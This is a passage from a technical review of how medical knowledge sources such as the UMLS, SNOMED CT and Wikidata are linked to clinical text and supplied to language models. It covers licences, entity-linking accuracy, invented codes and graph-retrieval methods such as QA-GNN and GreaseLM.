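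The top score is probably a little too high, because data from the patients used to test the final model had also been used to choose its concepts. In each of ten rounds, the team held back a different tenth of the patients for testing, but the final model pooled the concepts chosen in all ten rounds. Without the pooling, the gain over words alone was not statistically significant. Facts about drugs from Wikidata and from NDF-RT, a specialist US drug terminology, each changed the score by less than 0.01. On this task, a medical source was no better than a general one, and neither helped much until an algorithm had removed most of the concepts.

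### Drugs without their interactions

A resource can contain every concept a task needs but lack the facts about them. Pfundner and colleagues took a US list of 1,150 pairs of drugs whose interaction is serious enough to justify warning clinicians in any setting. Wikidata already had an item for every active ingredient on the list, so counting concepts would have put its coverage at 100%. But it had no property for recording that two drugs interact. The team proposed one, which the community accepted within a week, and then waited more than a month for permission to load the list with a bot.

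English Wikipedia did little better. For 91.3% of the pairs, neither drug's article named the other drug, and both articles did so for only 1.5%. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because the search was for the other drug's exact name, and many articles warned about a whole class of drugs or an enzyme that breaks the drug down. A pharmacist may need no more than that, but a patient would seldom know that such a warning applied to a particular tablet.

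A clinical pharmacist also read two of the articles closely. The one on warfarin, which prevents blood clots, left out several medicines that can make it dangerously strong, including amiodarone and fluconazole. It also included reports about herbal remedies that did not meet minimal standards of evidence. Editors have had more than a decade to improve these pages, so the percentages are out of date. The risk remains, because a program that finds no interaction in a volunteer-written source cannot distinguish a safe combination from one that nobody has written about.

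### What Wikipedia does better

Wikipedia explains things much better than the UMLS does. A UMLS entry for achalasia consists of names, codes, relations and perhaps a one-sentence definition, whereas a patient can learn from an encyclopedia article what the disease feels like and why food gets stuck.

Wikipedia is also a good source of everyday words. Its redirect pages take a reader who types one name to an article under another, and Chu-Carroll and Fan used them as a ready-made list of synonyms. Park and colleagues mention earlier research that mined Wikipedia for pairs of lay and professional terms to improve the consumer vocabulary in the UMLS.

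An article's focus on one disease can also be an advantage. When Lagunes-García and colleagues extracted symptoms automatically, 73% of the terms they kept from Wikipedia were correct, against 64% from research paper abstracts. They suggest that abstracts often describe individual patients, whose other illnesses get mixed in with the disease under study. The software also confused other conditions with symptoms in Wikipedia, taking anaemia for a symptom of heart failure when the article listed it as something that can bring on heart failure.

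Another advantage of Wikipedia is that an editor can correct an article within minutes of a new finding, while the UMLS comes out only twice a year. Mistakes and vandalism can appear just as fast, so a clinical system should work from a dated copy that someone has checked. Lagunes-García and colleagues saved 26 dated copies in about a year, which also let them track how the description of a disease changed.

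Developers can combine the two. *A Smart Mobile App to Simplify Medical Documents and Improve Health Literacy* (Hendawi, Alian and Li, 2022) describes an app that explains difficult terms in doctors' notes. The app takes its concepts mainly from the UMLS and extends them with Wikidata. People answered questions about the notes better with the app than without it, especially those who had scored low on a test of health literacy. The study compared the whole app with no app, so it does not show how much Wikidata contributed.

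### Licences

Wikipedia and its related resources are far simpler to reuse than the UMLS. Wikidata's contributors give up their rights in the data, so anyone may copy, change or sell it. Wikipedia's text and DBpedia are also free for commercial use, but users must credit the source and release adapted versions under the same terms.

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) issues UMLS licences free of charge, but only to individuals, not to companies or hospitals. NLM's *License Agreement* requires software applications to include identifiers that let others trace each piece of data to its source vocabulary. Further restrictions vary by vocabulary, and NLM groups them into numbered levels.

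Level 0 vocabularies, which include MeSH and RxNorm, have no restrictions beyond the standard licence. They supplied 42.6% of the names in the Metathesaurus in the first release of 2025, according to the National Library of Medicine (NLM), and Level 3 vocabularies supplied another 34.9%. Under the terms listed in NLM's *License Category Help*, licensees may not publish, translate or sell Level 3 material or create derivative works from it, among other restrictions. A public knowledge graph could well count as a derivative work.

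SNOMED CT has its own level, Level 9, which contains 20% of the names. It is free to use in the United States and other countries that belong to SNOMED International, but NLM warns that fees may apply elsewhere. A U.S. company that sells its product worldwide therefore needs to check whether fees apply in each market.

The library offers a download of only the Level 0 vocabularies, as the NLM Technical Bulletin announced with the 2026AA release. This is the easiest way to build a graph for wide distribution, but it leaves out more than half of the names, including all those from SNOMED CT, the vocabulary with the best coverage of the diabetes posts. Taking SNOMED CT codes from Wikidata instead would not necessarily avoid the licence restrictions, because including a code in an open database does not change the licence of the vocabulary it comes from.

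Language models raise a question that the older licences were not written to cover. In *SNOMED CT license and LLMs*, an undated thread on SNOMED International's forum, a developer asks about training a model in a member country and using it in others. The respondent promises guidance but does not settle the matter. Until the answer is clear, it is safer for developers to get written permission.

### Specialised graphs and the choice by task

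A third option is an existing biomedical graph. PrimeKG, from a group at Harvard, connects diseases with genes, drugs and symptoms. The Monarch graph concentrates on links between genes and the visible effects of disease. Another graph comes from the US government's information centre on genetic and rare diseases (GARD). These graphs have fewer irrelevant entries than Wikidata and more facts about biology than the UMLS, but a hospital would still need the UMLS to connect them to the codes in its records.

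They also overlap. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (2025) compared the sources of 16 such graphs and found that eight of them, including all three above, use the Human Phenotype Ontology, which is also in the UMLS. If two of these graphs list the same symptom for a rare disease, both may have taken it from the same entry, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is correct.

The table gives a reasonable starting point for four common tasks, but a developer should still test any choice on a sample of the texts the system will handle.

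| Task | Main source | Useful addition | Chief risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding records | UMLS, especially SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM | Wikidata names for languages other than English | SNOMED CT fees outside member countries |
| Drug checking | RxNorm for drug names, with an interaction list that experts maintain | Wikidata for links between drug identifiers | Treating a missing interaction as proof of safety |
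| Patient wording | SNOMED CT and the consumer vocabulary in the UMLS | Wikipedia articles and redirects | Everyday phrases that no resource contains |
| Rare disease | Human Phenotype Ontology, PrimeKG or the GARD graph | UMLS to connect the graph to patients' records | Counting one entry as several independent sources |

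## Matching the words of a record to medical concepts

A program can use a medical knowledge graph only after working out which concepts a text mentions, a task called entity linking. Mistakes in entity linking affect every later step. For example, if a patient has rheumatoid arthritis and the program links "RA" in the record to the right atrium, it will look up facts about the heart.

### An invented note, step by step

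Suppose a doctor in an emergency department writes:

> 58-year-old man with RA. Denies chest pain but short of breath for 2 days, O2 sat 91% on RA. Pneumonia in 2021. Father had a heart attack at 52. Possible pulmonary embolism.

The program first finds mentions, the stretches of text that refer to something medical. It has to mark "short of breath" as one mention, since "breath" alone is not a symptom. For each mention, it then lists concepts with a matching or similar name as candidates. The candidates for "RA" include rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium and room air.

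Next it chooses one candidate, usually based on the surrounding words. The first "RA" is something the man has, so it means rheumatoid arthritis. The second follows an oxygen reading, so it means room air, meaning that he was breathing without extra oxygen. A program that assigns each abbreviation only one meaning per note will get one of them wrong.

Finally, the program records the context of each concept:

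| Mention | Concept | Context |
|---|---|---|
| RA (first) | Rheumatoid arthritis | Present |
| chest pain | Chest pain | Denied |
| short of breath | Breathlessness | Present |
| RA (second) | Room air | Condition of the oxygen reading |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Past |
| heart attack | Myocardial infarction | Father's |
| pulmonary embolism | Pulmonary embolism | Uncertain |

A program that kept only the concepts would list chest pain and a heart attack among the man's own problems and treat the suspected embolism (a blood clot in the lung) as confirmed.

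### Negation, time and family

Simple rules can identify many of the negated findings in a record. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) tested a rule-based program called NegEx in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. According to a follow-up paper, *Evaluation of negation phrases in narrative clinical reports*, NegEx marks a UMLS phrase as absent if it appears within six words after a negation word. On sentences from hospital discharge summaries, NegEx caught 78% of the negated phrases, and 84% of the phrases it marked as negated were negated.

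In the invented note, "short of breath" falls within six words of "denies", so the rule would wrongly mark the man's main complaint as absent.

Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) extended the method in *ConText*. *ContextD*, which adapts it to Dutch, explains that the program starts by assuming that every condition is present, recent and the patient's own. A trigger word changes one of these assumptions for the rest of the sentence or until a termination word. In the invented note, "denies" would apply to chest pain but stop at "but", and "father" would mark the heart attack as someone else's. Some triggers apply to the words before them, as in "viral infection is ruled out". ConText did well on negation but only moderately on past conditions and on those of other people.

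It is hard to tell from a record whether a condition is current or past, partly because doctors use the same words in different ways. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) is a test of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, and software first generated the answers from the notes. The software interpreted "history of CHF" as congestive heart failure that had resolved, whereas doctors usually mean that it is chronic. Largely because of this kind of error, 56% of the answers Stinard audited were defective. In eight other items, the answer key wrongly attributed a disease from the family history section to the patient.

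A program should keep relatives' illnesses and attach each one to the right relative. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* gives examples from Spanish children's records, including a grandfather with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. This matters to the child's doctor because the condition often runs in families.

Newer systems learn these distinctions from examples. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) sorts conditions into six classes: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional and associated with someone else. General-purpose models are not necessarily better at this. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* found that a small model trained for the task recognised negation in German emergency notes more reliably than a Mistral language model without such training. *Benchmarking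 large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* found that language models did well on diabetes and obesity in hospital notes but worse on pain and family history.

Correct labels help only if the rest of the system uses them. When Stinard added context labels to a graph of each patient's facts, accuracy rose by 22.7 percentage points on questions about negation but fell by 30 points on questions about past conditions. The losses went away once the system also selected facts by the type of question, for example by looking for past conditions to answer questions about the past. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each category had only 20 to 30 questions, and Stinard wrote the test, built the system and founded a company that may sell it.

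### How the tools find a concept

Dictionary tools such as cTAKES and the National Library of Medicine's MetaMap compare the words of a text with the names in a vocabulary. Park and colleagues used cTAKES with an extension called YTEX to find the concepts in their diabetes posts. The software split each post into sentences and words, generated variants of each word and labelled the parts of speech. It then looked up the resulting terms among the names in the MRCONSO table. When a term could mean several things, YTEX picked the most likely concept. These tools are fast and return only concepts that exist, but they miss wording that no vocabulary contains.

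scispaCy, a free software package, divides the work in two. A trained model marks the stretches of text that look like medical terms, and a separate component looks them up in the UMLS. A developer can therefore switch to a new UMLS release without retraining the model. Other components can handle the context. The pipeline in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, for instance, adds abbreviation detection and a negation tool called medspaCy.

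Embedding methods can match names that have no words in common. SapBERT, a language model trained on UMLS synonyms, turns each name into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that names for the same concept, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", get similar numbers. To link a mention, the program computes its embedding and retrieves the names in the vocabulary with the most similar embeddings. It retrieves names even when the vocabulary has no suitable concept. And if the program embeds only the mention, the two uses of "RA" in the invented note get the same embedding.

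A language model can use the rest of the sentence to choose among candidate concepts. In *Transformer-based approach for symptom recognition and multilingual linking*, SapBERT proposed candidates for symptoms in Spanish notes and GPT-3.5 reranked the top five. The system, which also looked for exact matches in a dictionary, chose the right code for 61% of the mentions in the Spanish test set. The results depended most on which collection of names the system searched.

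The language model can also do the searching. In *UMCR* (Lamarche and Zouag, 2026), the model receives the mention, the full text and written guidelines on what to link. It can take up to eight actions, such as searching the UMLS or looking at a concept's details, before it picks a concept or decides that none fits. Most linked mentions needed several searches.

### Results on real clinical notes

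The most informative comparison of methods comes from a competition that ran from December 2023 to March 2024. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators with clinical backgrounds linked 74,808 stretches of text in 272 discharge notes from a Boston hospital to SNOMED CT. Each entry's score depended on how far its links overlapped with the annotators', character by character. If a program marked only "CT" where an annotator had marked "CT head", it matched two of the seven characters. The final score was an average over concepts, so rare concepts counted as much as common ones.

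Three quite different methods won the prizes. KIRI, a dictionary tool built partly from the annotated training notes, scored 0.420. A pair of trained models scored 0.419, and a system based on generative language models scored 0.378. Agreement between the annotators was 0.85, which Davidson and colleagues treat as the highest achievable score.

The number of training examples mattered more than the method. KIRI scored 0.53 on concepts that appeared in the training notes but 0.27 on those that did not, and the other two winners showed a similar drop. Some concepts were hard because people had trouble telling them apart. Annotators usually linked "stable" and similar phrases to "patient's condition stable" but sometimes to "symptom not changed", on which all three winners scored zero.

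Davidson and colleagues judged that none of the entries was usable for clinical decision support. The scores also don't account for negation, because the annotators did not mark it. An entry could get full credit for linking "denies chest pain" to chest pain.

Lamarche and Zouag later compared several tools on this collection and on another set of discharge notes. The table gives the tools' F1 scores, which drop when a tool makes wrong links or misses correct ones.

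| Tool | Method | Other discharge notes | Competition notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMCR | Language model searches the UMLS | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| AutoPCR | SapBERT finds candidates and a language model chooses | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| QuickUMLS | Dictionary | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| KIRI | Dictionary built with annotated notes from the competition | Not tested | 0.55 |

Letting the model search worked better than either a plain dictionary or a fixed list of candidates. KIRI still did much better on the competition notes, but its training examples came from the same collection, so it could learn the annotators' habits as well as the medical terms. That advantage may not hold at another hospital. Another trained tool, CONORM, scored 0.65 on the kind of patient forum posts it was built for and 0.15 on drug labels.

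Finding mentions of medical concepts seems easier than linking them. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 score of 83.3% for finding mentions in 220 outpatient documents, but an overlap score of only 39.4% for linking them to SNOMED CT. The gap is large, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

### Codes that do not exist

When a language model writes a code from memory, it generates the code piece by piece and can produce one that does not exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assigned SNOMED CT codes to the competition's discharge notes.

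When the models had no search tool, 11% to 19% of the codes they wrote were not in the US edition of SNOMED CT. Counting each distinct code only once raises the range to 19% to 55%, because most of the invented codes appeared just a few times. Another 3% to 5% of the distinct codes were real but retired.

The worst results were for short laboratory abbreviations such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from LOINC, the laboratory vocabulary, instead of one from SNOMED CT. One of its LOINC codes for MCV was correct, but another was for the maximum size of a tumour.

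Software can catch most invented SNOMED CT codes without any medical knowledge. The last digit of each code is a check digit calculated from the others, as in a credit card number. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the invented codes failed this check. ICD-10 codes have no check digit, so a program has to look them up in the official list. One model in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) produced "Z99.999W", which looks like an ICD-10 code but matches none.

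Accuracy was also low. Even when Born and colleagues told the models exactly which words to link, the models chose the right code only 30% to 45% of the time. These percentages are less reliable than the counts of invented codes because they depend on how the notes were annotated. The researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing tool, and they used that tool to re-annotate the notes, which they acknowledge favours their own product. All three models are older than their makers' best current ones, which may do better.

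Giving the models a list of real candidates almost eliminated invented codes. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each produced one, and GPT-5.2 produced none. But their overlap scores were still only 12% to 15%, compared with 50% for KIRI after retraining on the new annotations. The search was weak because it offered five candidates per mention and compared the mention only with each concept's full formal name. An abbreviation such as "MCV" may look nothing like that name, so the right concept was probably often missing from the list.

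Search tools can do far better on simpler tasks. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) cites work in which language models with lookup tools were almost perfectly accurate at finding the ICD-10-CM code for a single term. A single term lacks most of what makes a real note difficult, including abbreviations and context.

### Real codes for the wrong condition

A real code for the wrong condition is harder to catch than a nonexistent one, because it passes any check that the code exists. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors by models coding outpatient notes. The models had to choose up to 12 billing codes for each visit from about 72,000 in ICD-10-CM.

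With a simple prompt, the best model had an F1 score of 43.0%. The score rose to 53.8% when codes in the right part of the hierarchy, up to two levels above the exact code, also counted as correct. Many of the mistakes were therefore near misses, such as coding pain in the left knee (M25.562) as pain in the right knee (M25.561). Such a mistake can still be serious for the patient if someone relies on the code to decide which knee to treat.

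Other mistakes came from ignoring context or coding rules. The models coded suspected conditions, although outpatient coders should code only confirmed ones. They also added codes for symptoms that a diagnosis already explained, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a displaced spinal disc. In one case, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and gave the patient a diabetes code.

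Yuan and colleagues tried to correct such errors with a second step. Software collected codes close to the model's first answer in the ICD-10-CM hierarchy or index, and a language model chose among their descriptions. This raised the F1 score of Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6% to 47.2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had started at 55.6% with a better prompt, did not improve. The method can only repair an answer that is already close, because otherwise the correct code will not be among the candidates.

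### Precision and coverage in exam questions

Developers of systems that use the UMLS to answer exam questions seldom check how well their tools link words to concepts. Zeng and colleagues found 17 systems with an identifiable linking tool, ten of which used scispaCy. The developers did not report how much of each question the tool had linked for any of the 17.

Zeng and colleagues compared scispaCy with MetaMap by running both on ten MedQA questions and checking every link for the 40 answer options by hand. They counted a link as too general if the option expressed the concept but the concept had no clinical value.

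| Result for 40 answer options | MetaMap | scispaCy |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 180 | 122 |
| Correct | 64 (35.6%) | 57 (46.7%) |
| Too general | 45 | 23 |
| Wrong | 71 | 42 |
| Options with at least one correct link | 40 | 36 |

scispaCy had better precision, meaning that more of its links were correct. MetaMap had better coverage, with a correct concept for every option. Neither tool is clearly better overall. A later step can discard MetaMap's wrong links, if it can recognise them, but it cannot recover a concept that scispaCy never found. The sample is small, and short answer options may be harder to link than full sentences, so the percentages may not apply to patient records.

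A large number of links is not a sign of quality. MetaMap linked an average of 116.5 concepts per MedQA test question, and the questions average 116.6 words. That is almost one concept per word, so many of the links are probably to words of no clinical interest. Zeng and colleagues also ran the tools without negation detection, so these counts include symptoms that the patient denies.

The number of links also depends on the UMLS release. When Zeng and colleagues kept scispaCy's trained model fixed and replaced the 2020AA release with 2021AA, the average number of linked concepts per question rose from 57.7 to 71.8. It then fell to 67.5 with 2023AA. They did not check whether the additional links were correct, so the rise does not show that 2021AA is the better release.

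Restricting the source vocabularies can have a much larger effect, depending on which ones remain. Using only the lightly licensed Level 0 vocabularies reduced the average from 67.5 to 62.6 concepts per question, a loss of about 7%, although they supply less than half of the names in the Metathesaurus. Developers who want to avoid the stricter licences may therefore lose little on questions of this kind. Using only the Disease Database and the drug database DrugBank left about one.

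Several well-known systems made that second choice, including QA-GNN, a 2021 system that combines a language model with a graph. In its released data for the MedQA test set, only 3.3% of the question texts had no link, but 58.8% of the answer options had none. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of linking tool, since MetaMap left only about 1% of the options unlinked. But DRAGON, a later system that used scispaCy as QA-GNN did, drew on more source vocabularies and left 24.5% unlinked. QA-GNN's narrow choice of sources therefore probably explains much of the gap.

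MetaMap and scispaCy both linked at least one concept in every MedQA test question, but they differed on the answer options. MetaMap linked the correct answer in 98.2% of questions and all four options in 96.4%, compared with 86.1% and 65.0% for scispaCy. Measuring coverage of the question alone would miss this difference. An unlinked option leaves the system without graph evidence for that answer, and some systems substitute an unrelated concept.

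Developers should report precision and coverage separately for the question and for each answer option. They should also report coverage of the correct answer on its own, because a tool that mostly links incorrect options to medical concepts could otherwise appear to do well.

The same rule can be adapted to patient records by replacing the question with the findings in the note, and the answer options with the diagnoses the doctor is considering. In the invented note, a tool might link breathlessness and the low oxygen reading but miss "pulmonary embolism". Its coverage of the findings would look good, but the system could not look up anything about the most dangerous possibility.

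## Building the graph and giving the relevant part to a model

The UMLS comes as database tables, so a developer first has to turn them into a graph. Once a program has matched a question or a note to UMLS concepts, it can use the graph to look up how those concepts are related. It then has to find the few relations that matter for the case and pass them to the language model in a usable form.

### From database tables to triples

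Of the 25 studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, 22 converted the UMLS into triples. The other three looked up definitions, semantic types or synonyms for individual concepts and built no graph.

Converting the UMLS into a graph usually requires only two tables, MRREL for the relations and MRCONSO for the concepts' names. For example, one MRREL row for achalasia becomes the triple (esophageal achalasia, child of, other diseases of esophagus).

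Some rows should not become links. In a list of relation codes from the National Library of Medicine, XR means "not related", and RL marks similar concepts, which can turn out to be the same concept under one identifier. A program that converts every row without checking its code may link concepts that a vocabulary lists as unrelated, or link a concept to itself.

*2008AB MEDCIN Source Information* explains that MRREL also contains each relation twice, once in each direction. The fine labels come in matching pairs, such as has_part and part_of. Keeping both rows lets a program follow the relation either way, but it doubles the number of triples without adding any facts. So triple counts from two graphs are comparable only if both developers treated these pairs the same way.

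Most of the graphs contain only names and relations. The triple for achalasia leaves out the disease's definition, its semantic type and the note that excludes congenital cardiospasm from the code. It usually leaves out the source too, although the National Library of Medicine labels every relation with the vocabulary it came from. Because the UMLS keeps conflicting relations, a graph without those labels can contain two contradictory triples and no way to trace either one to its source.

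### Choosing what goes into the graph

The UMLS installation program, MetamorphoSys, lets developers leave out particular vocabularies, languages and kinds of name. None of the 25 studies used a whole release, and those that described their filters each used a different set. The resulting graphs range from fewer than 10,000 to 2.53 million concepts.

The most common choice was to keep a single source vocabulary. This makes the graph smaller and more consistent, but it breaks any chain of facts that crosses vocabularies. For example, a program that finds a suitable tablet for a disease may need the disease from SNOMED CT, the drug class from a drug classification and the tablet's strength from RxNorm.

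Some developers also cut the number of relation types, in one case to four. Leaving out sibling relations is often sensible, since they connect a disease such as achalasia to every other disease under the same heading. The category RO ("other") is worth keeping because it contains finding sites and causative agents, which are among the most useful relations for diagnosis.

The graph and the linking tool should come from the same UMLS release. scispaCy uses the 2020AA release by default, so it can return concept identifiers that a graph built from the 2025AB release no longer contains. The National Library of Medicine's table of retired identifiers can repair some of these mismatches, but the developer has to apply it.

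### Finding the relevant part

QA-GNN, GreaseLM and DRAGON, three of the best-known systems, find a subgraph in much the same way:

1. Link the question and one answer option to concepts. These are the starting concepts.
2. From each starting concept, follow relations for up to K steps.
3. Keep the concepts that lie on a path between two starting concepts.
4. Score each of these for its relevance to the question and the option.
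5. Keep the starting concepts and the highest-scoring others, up to a limit of 200.
6. Add every relation between the concepts that remain.

The program repeats this for each answer option.

Most systems set K to 2. For the exam question about the man with wasting in one arm and stiffness in one leg, suppose the graph connects muscle wasting to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and the disease to the SOD1 gene. The path from muscle wasting to SOD1 then has two steps, and its middle concept is the diagnosis, which does not appear in the question. With K set to 1, the program would miss the diagnosis.

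A larger K adds more distant connections, but the subgraph grows very quickly because each new concept brings its own neighbours. Zeng and colleagues measured this on PubMedQA, a benchmark of yes/no/maybe research questions. With the full 2025AB release, the average subgraph for a single question grew from thousands of concepts at K=2 to more than a million at K=5, which is over a quarter of the Metathesaurus.

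The size also depends on which paths the program keeps. Most systems pool the concepts from the question and the answer and keep paths between any two of them. A stricter rule keeps only paths from a question concept to an answer concept. Zeng and colleagues compared the two rules on MedQA at K=2:

| Graph | Paths kept | Average concepts | Average relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UMLS, 2025AB | Between any linked concepts | 46,871 | 385,342 |
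| Full UMLS, 2025AB | From question to answer only | 537 | 4,981 |
| DRAGON's filtered UMLS | Between any linked concepts | 5,750 | 16,823 |
| DRAGON's filtered UMLS | From question to answer only | 96 | 94 |

The looser rule includes every short path between two of the patient's symptoms, even if it is unrelated to the possible answers. The stricter rule removes these paths and makes the subgraph 87 times smaller on the full UMLS. But it finds nothing if the answer option has no linked concept, and some questions still produce well over a thousand concepts.

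### The 200-concept limit

QA-GNN scores a concept by adding the concept's name to the text of the question and answer option, then using a language model to calculate how probable the name is in that context. GreaseLM uses the same method, while DRAGON compares word embeddings, which is faster. Either way, the choice of evidence depends on a language model or embeddings trained on ordinary text. A rare disease that seldom appears in that text could get a low score, even though a graph might help most with rare diseases.

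In the data released with the three systems, the average subgraph had about 298 concepts before pruning, and 70% to 73% of the subgraphs exceeded the limit of 200. After pruning, only about 1.5 concepts from the answer remained for each pair of a question and an option, which is less than 1% of a full subgraph of 200. The model therefore received plenty of information about the patient's symptoms but very little about what distinguished the answers.

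Zeng and colleagues attribute the shortage to both linking and pruning. Linking may well be the larger cause, since the options are short and many never had a linked concept. They do not report how many answer concepts there were before pruning, so it is unclear how many the limit removed. Developers could guard against losses from pruning by reserving places for answer concepts.

### Serine and ethanol

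Zeng and colleagues inspected the released code of several systems, including QA-GNN and GreaseLM, and found that the programs inserted unrelated concepts when they had no linked ones. They inserted serine, an amino acid, if the question had no linked concept, and ethanol if the answer had none.

Ethanol is a particularly bad placeholder because it has real medical relations. If a patient has liver disease, the program might find a path from the disease to ethanol and attach it to an answer that has nothing to do with alcohol. If two answer options are unlinked, they get the same placeholder, so the graph can do little to help the model choose between them.

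*GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) reports that 5% of MedQA examples yielded no concept, and that in these cases a dummy node filled with zeros represented the graph so that it would contribute nothing. Zeng and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh on *GreaseLM* when they state that none of the papers disclosed what happens when linking fails. However, *GreaseLM* does not mention serine, ethanol, or the 59% of examples in which the answer option had no link.

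QA-GNN had similar accuracy with other placeholders or with no retrieval. A clinical system should still report when it finds no evidence, because a doctor who sees a subgraph beside a recommendation will reasonably assume that it concerns the patient.

### Faster searches with LogosKG

Searches of more than two steps are slow as well as large. *LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) speeds them up by turning the search into matrix multiplication. It stores the graph as three tables of zeros and ones. SUB records which concept begins each triple, OBJ records which concept ends it, and REL records which relation it uses.

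To take one step, the program marks the starting concepts in a list, *q*. Multiplying *q* by SUB picks out the triples that begin with those concepts, and multiplying the result by OBJ gives the concepts at the other end:

next concepts = *q* × SUB × OBJ

Repeating the multiplication K times follows the graph for K steps. Processors do this kind of calculation efficiently, especially when most of the entries are zero. The program can also recover the triples used at each step and look up their relations in REL to reconstruct the full path from a symptom to a disease.

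Cheng and colleagues timed their program against nine other tools on a part of the UMLS with 407,000 concepts and 3.4 million relations. The table gives average times in milliseconds for five of the versions and tools tested.

| Tool | K=1 | K=2 | K=3 | K=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogosKG on a graphics processor | 6 | 14 | 43 | 101 |
| LogosKG on an ordinary processor | 12 | 29 | 78 | 204 |
| GraphBLAS, another matrix tool | 3 | 44 | 292 | 415 |
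| NetworkX, a free graph library | 0.2 | 5 | 94 | 1,511 |
| Neo4j, a graph database | over 924 | over 1,946 | over 5,739 | none finished in 10 seconds |

At two steps (K=2), the setting in most medical systems, NetworkX was faster than LogosKG, but LogosKG was faster from three steps onwards. LogosKG can also split up a graph that is too large for memory. Cheng and colleagues describe it as suitable for graphs with billions of relations, but the largest one they tested had 86.5 million.

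Even when a long search is fast, the program still has to choose among the concepts it returns. Cheng and colleagues tried doing this in two rounds. In the first round, a language model suggests diagnoses from a patient's note, and the program discards any that the graph does not connect to the patient's findings within K steps. In the second, the model can choose further diagnoses from a list of diseases found in the graph.

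In one case, the model first suggested asthma, kidney stones, high blood sugar, lactic acidosis and hypovolemia (too little fluid in the bloodstream). With K=1, the program discarded kidney stones and hypovolemia. The model then correctly picked diabetes from eleven further candidates. The patient had newly diagnosed diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. Ketoacidosis often causes hypovolemia, so the filter probably removed a sound suggestion while keeping asthma. A larger K would remove fewer sound suggestions but let more wrong ones through, because more diseases would be reachable.

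Zitnik Lab's *KGARevion* starts with the language model instead of the graph. The model first proposes triples that seem relevant to the question, which avoids collecting every neighbour of every concept, but the system may miss relations that the model doesn't propose.

### Graph evidence as text

After retrieval, the simplest way to supply the subgraph is to write it into the prompt. Each triple becomes a line of text, such as "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, associated with, SOD1", and the question follows. Zeng and colleagues could identify the method used in 21 systems, five of which did this.

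Supplying the relevant part of the graph as text requires no training and works with any language model, including commercial ones whose inner workings the developer cannot access. A doctor can read exactly what the model received. A correction to the graph takes effect at the next question.

The main drawback is length. At ten words per relation, the average MedQA subgraph would be nearly four million words under the looser rule and about 50,000 under the stricter one. Even 50,000 words is a lot for one exam question, so the program has to narrow the subgraph further.

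The developer also has to decide what information to give the model about each concept. Most systems include only names and relations, although definitions and semantic types could help the model interpret an unfamiliar concept. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, no single format was best for every model and benchmark.

### A separate network for the graph

Nine systems keep the subgraph as a graph and process it with a separate module. In some of them, including QA-GNN and GreaseLM, the module is a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the connections between concepts. QA-GNN (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first of these systems for medical questions. Its graph combined the Disease Database from the UMLS with DrugBank and had 9,958 concepts and 44,561 relations.

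QA-GNN first uses a language model to turn the question and one answer option into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It adds this vector to the subgraph as an extra node and connects it to the linked concepts. Every other node starts with a vector based on the concept's name. The network then updates each node from its neighbours:

new vector of *t* = old vector of *t* + *f*(sum of α × *m* over *t* and its neighbours)

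Here *m* is the message from one neighbour, which depends on that neighbour's vector and its relation to *t*. The weight α determines how much the message counts and depends partly on the relevance scores from the pruning step. The function *f* is a small trained network.

After one update, a node has information from its direct neighbours. After two, information about muscle wasting can reach SOD1 through amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. For each option, QA-GNN makes five updates, then combines the original text vector, the updated question node and a summary of the graph into a score. It picks the option with the highest score.

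In QA-GNN, the text enters the graph as a single vector, so details such as a "not" may be lost. GreaseLM lets the text and graph exchange information repeatedly, through a special token added to the text and a special node added to the graph. In the version for MedQA, the first nine layers process the text alone. In each of the next three layers, the model joins the vectors of the special token and the special node, passes them through a small network and splits them again. The other words and concepts receive the mixed information in the following layer.

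Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps with negation. On 83 everyday questions containing a negative word, GreaseLM was right 69.9% of the time and QA-GNN 66.2%. The difference is about three questions, which is too small to confirm their claim.

This approach preserves the connections between concepts better than a list of sentences does, but it requires training and access to the language model's internal vectors. Training QA-GNN took about 20 hours on two graphics cards. A developer can add a new concept or triple without retraining, but the network has no learned settings for a new type of relation, and its existing settings were fitted to the old graph.

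It is also uncertain how much the network uses the connections in the graph. Yasunaga and colleagues trace the highest weights through the graph and present the result as the system's reasoning. However, *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reports that a very simple network that counts features of the graph outperformed more elaborate ones on two benchmarks of everyday and elementary science questions. It concludes that the elaborate networks may do little more than count.

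When Zhang and colleagues replaced the concepts' starting vectors with random numbers, GreaseLM's accuracy on everyday questions fell from 78.5% to 60.8%, well below the 73.1% of a language model with no graph. Starting vectors learned from the graph's own triples raised it to 77.7%, so the concepts' names are not essential. But the connections in the subgraph did not help when the starting vectors carried no information. Neither result is from medicine, but they give reason for caution because the medical versions use the same kind of network.

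### The graph as training data

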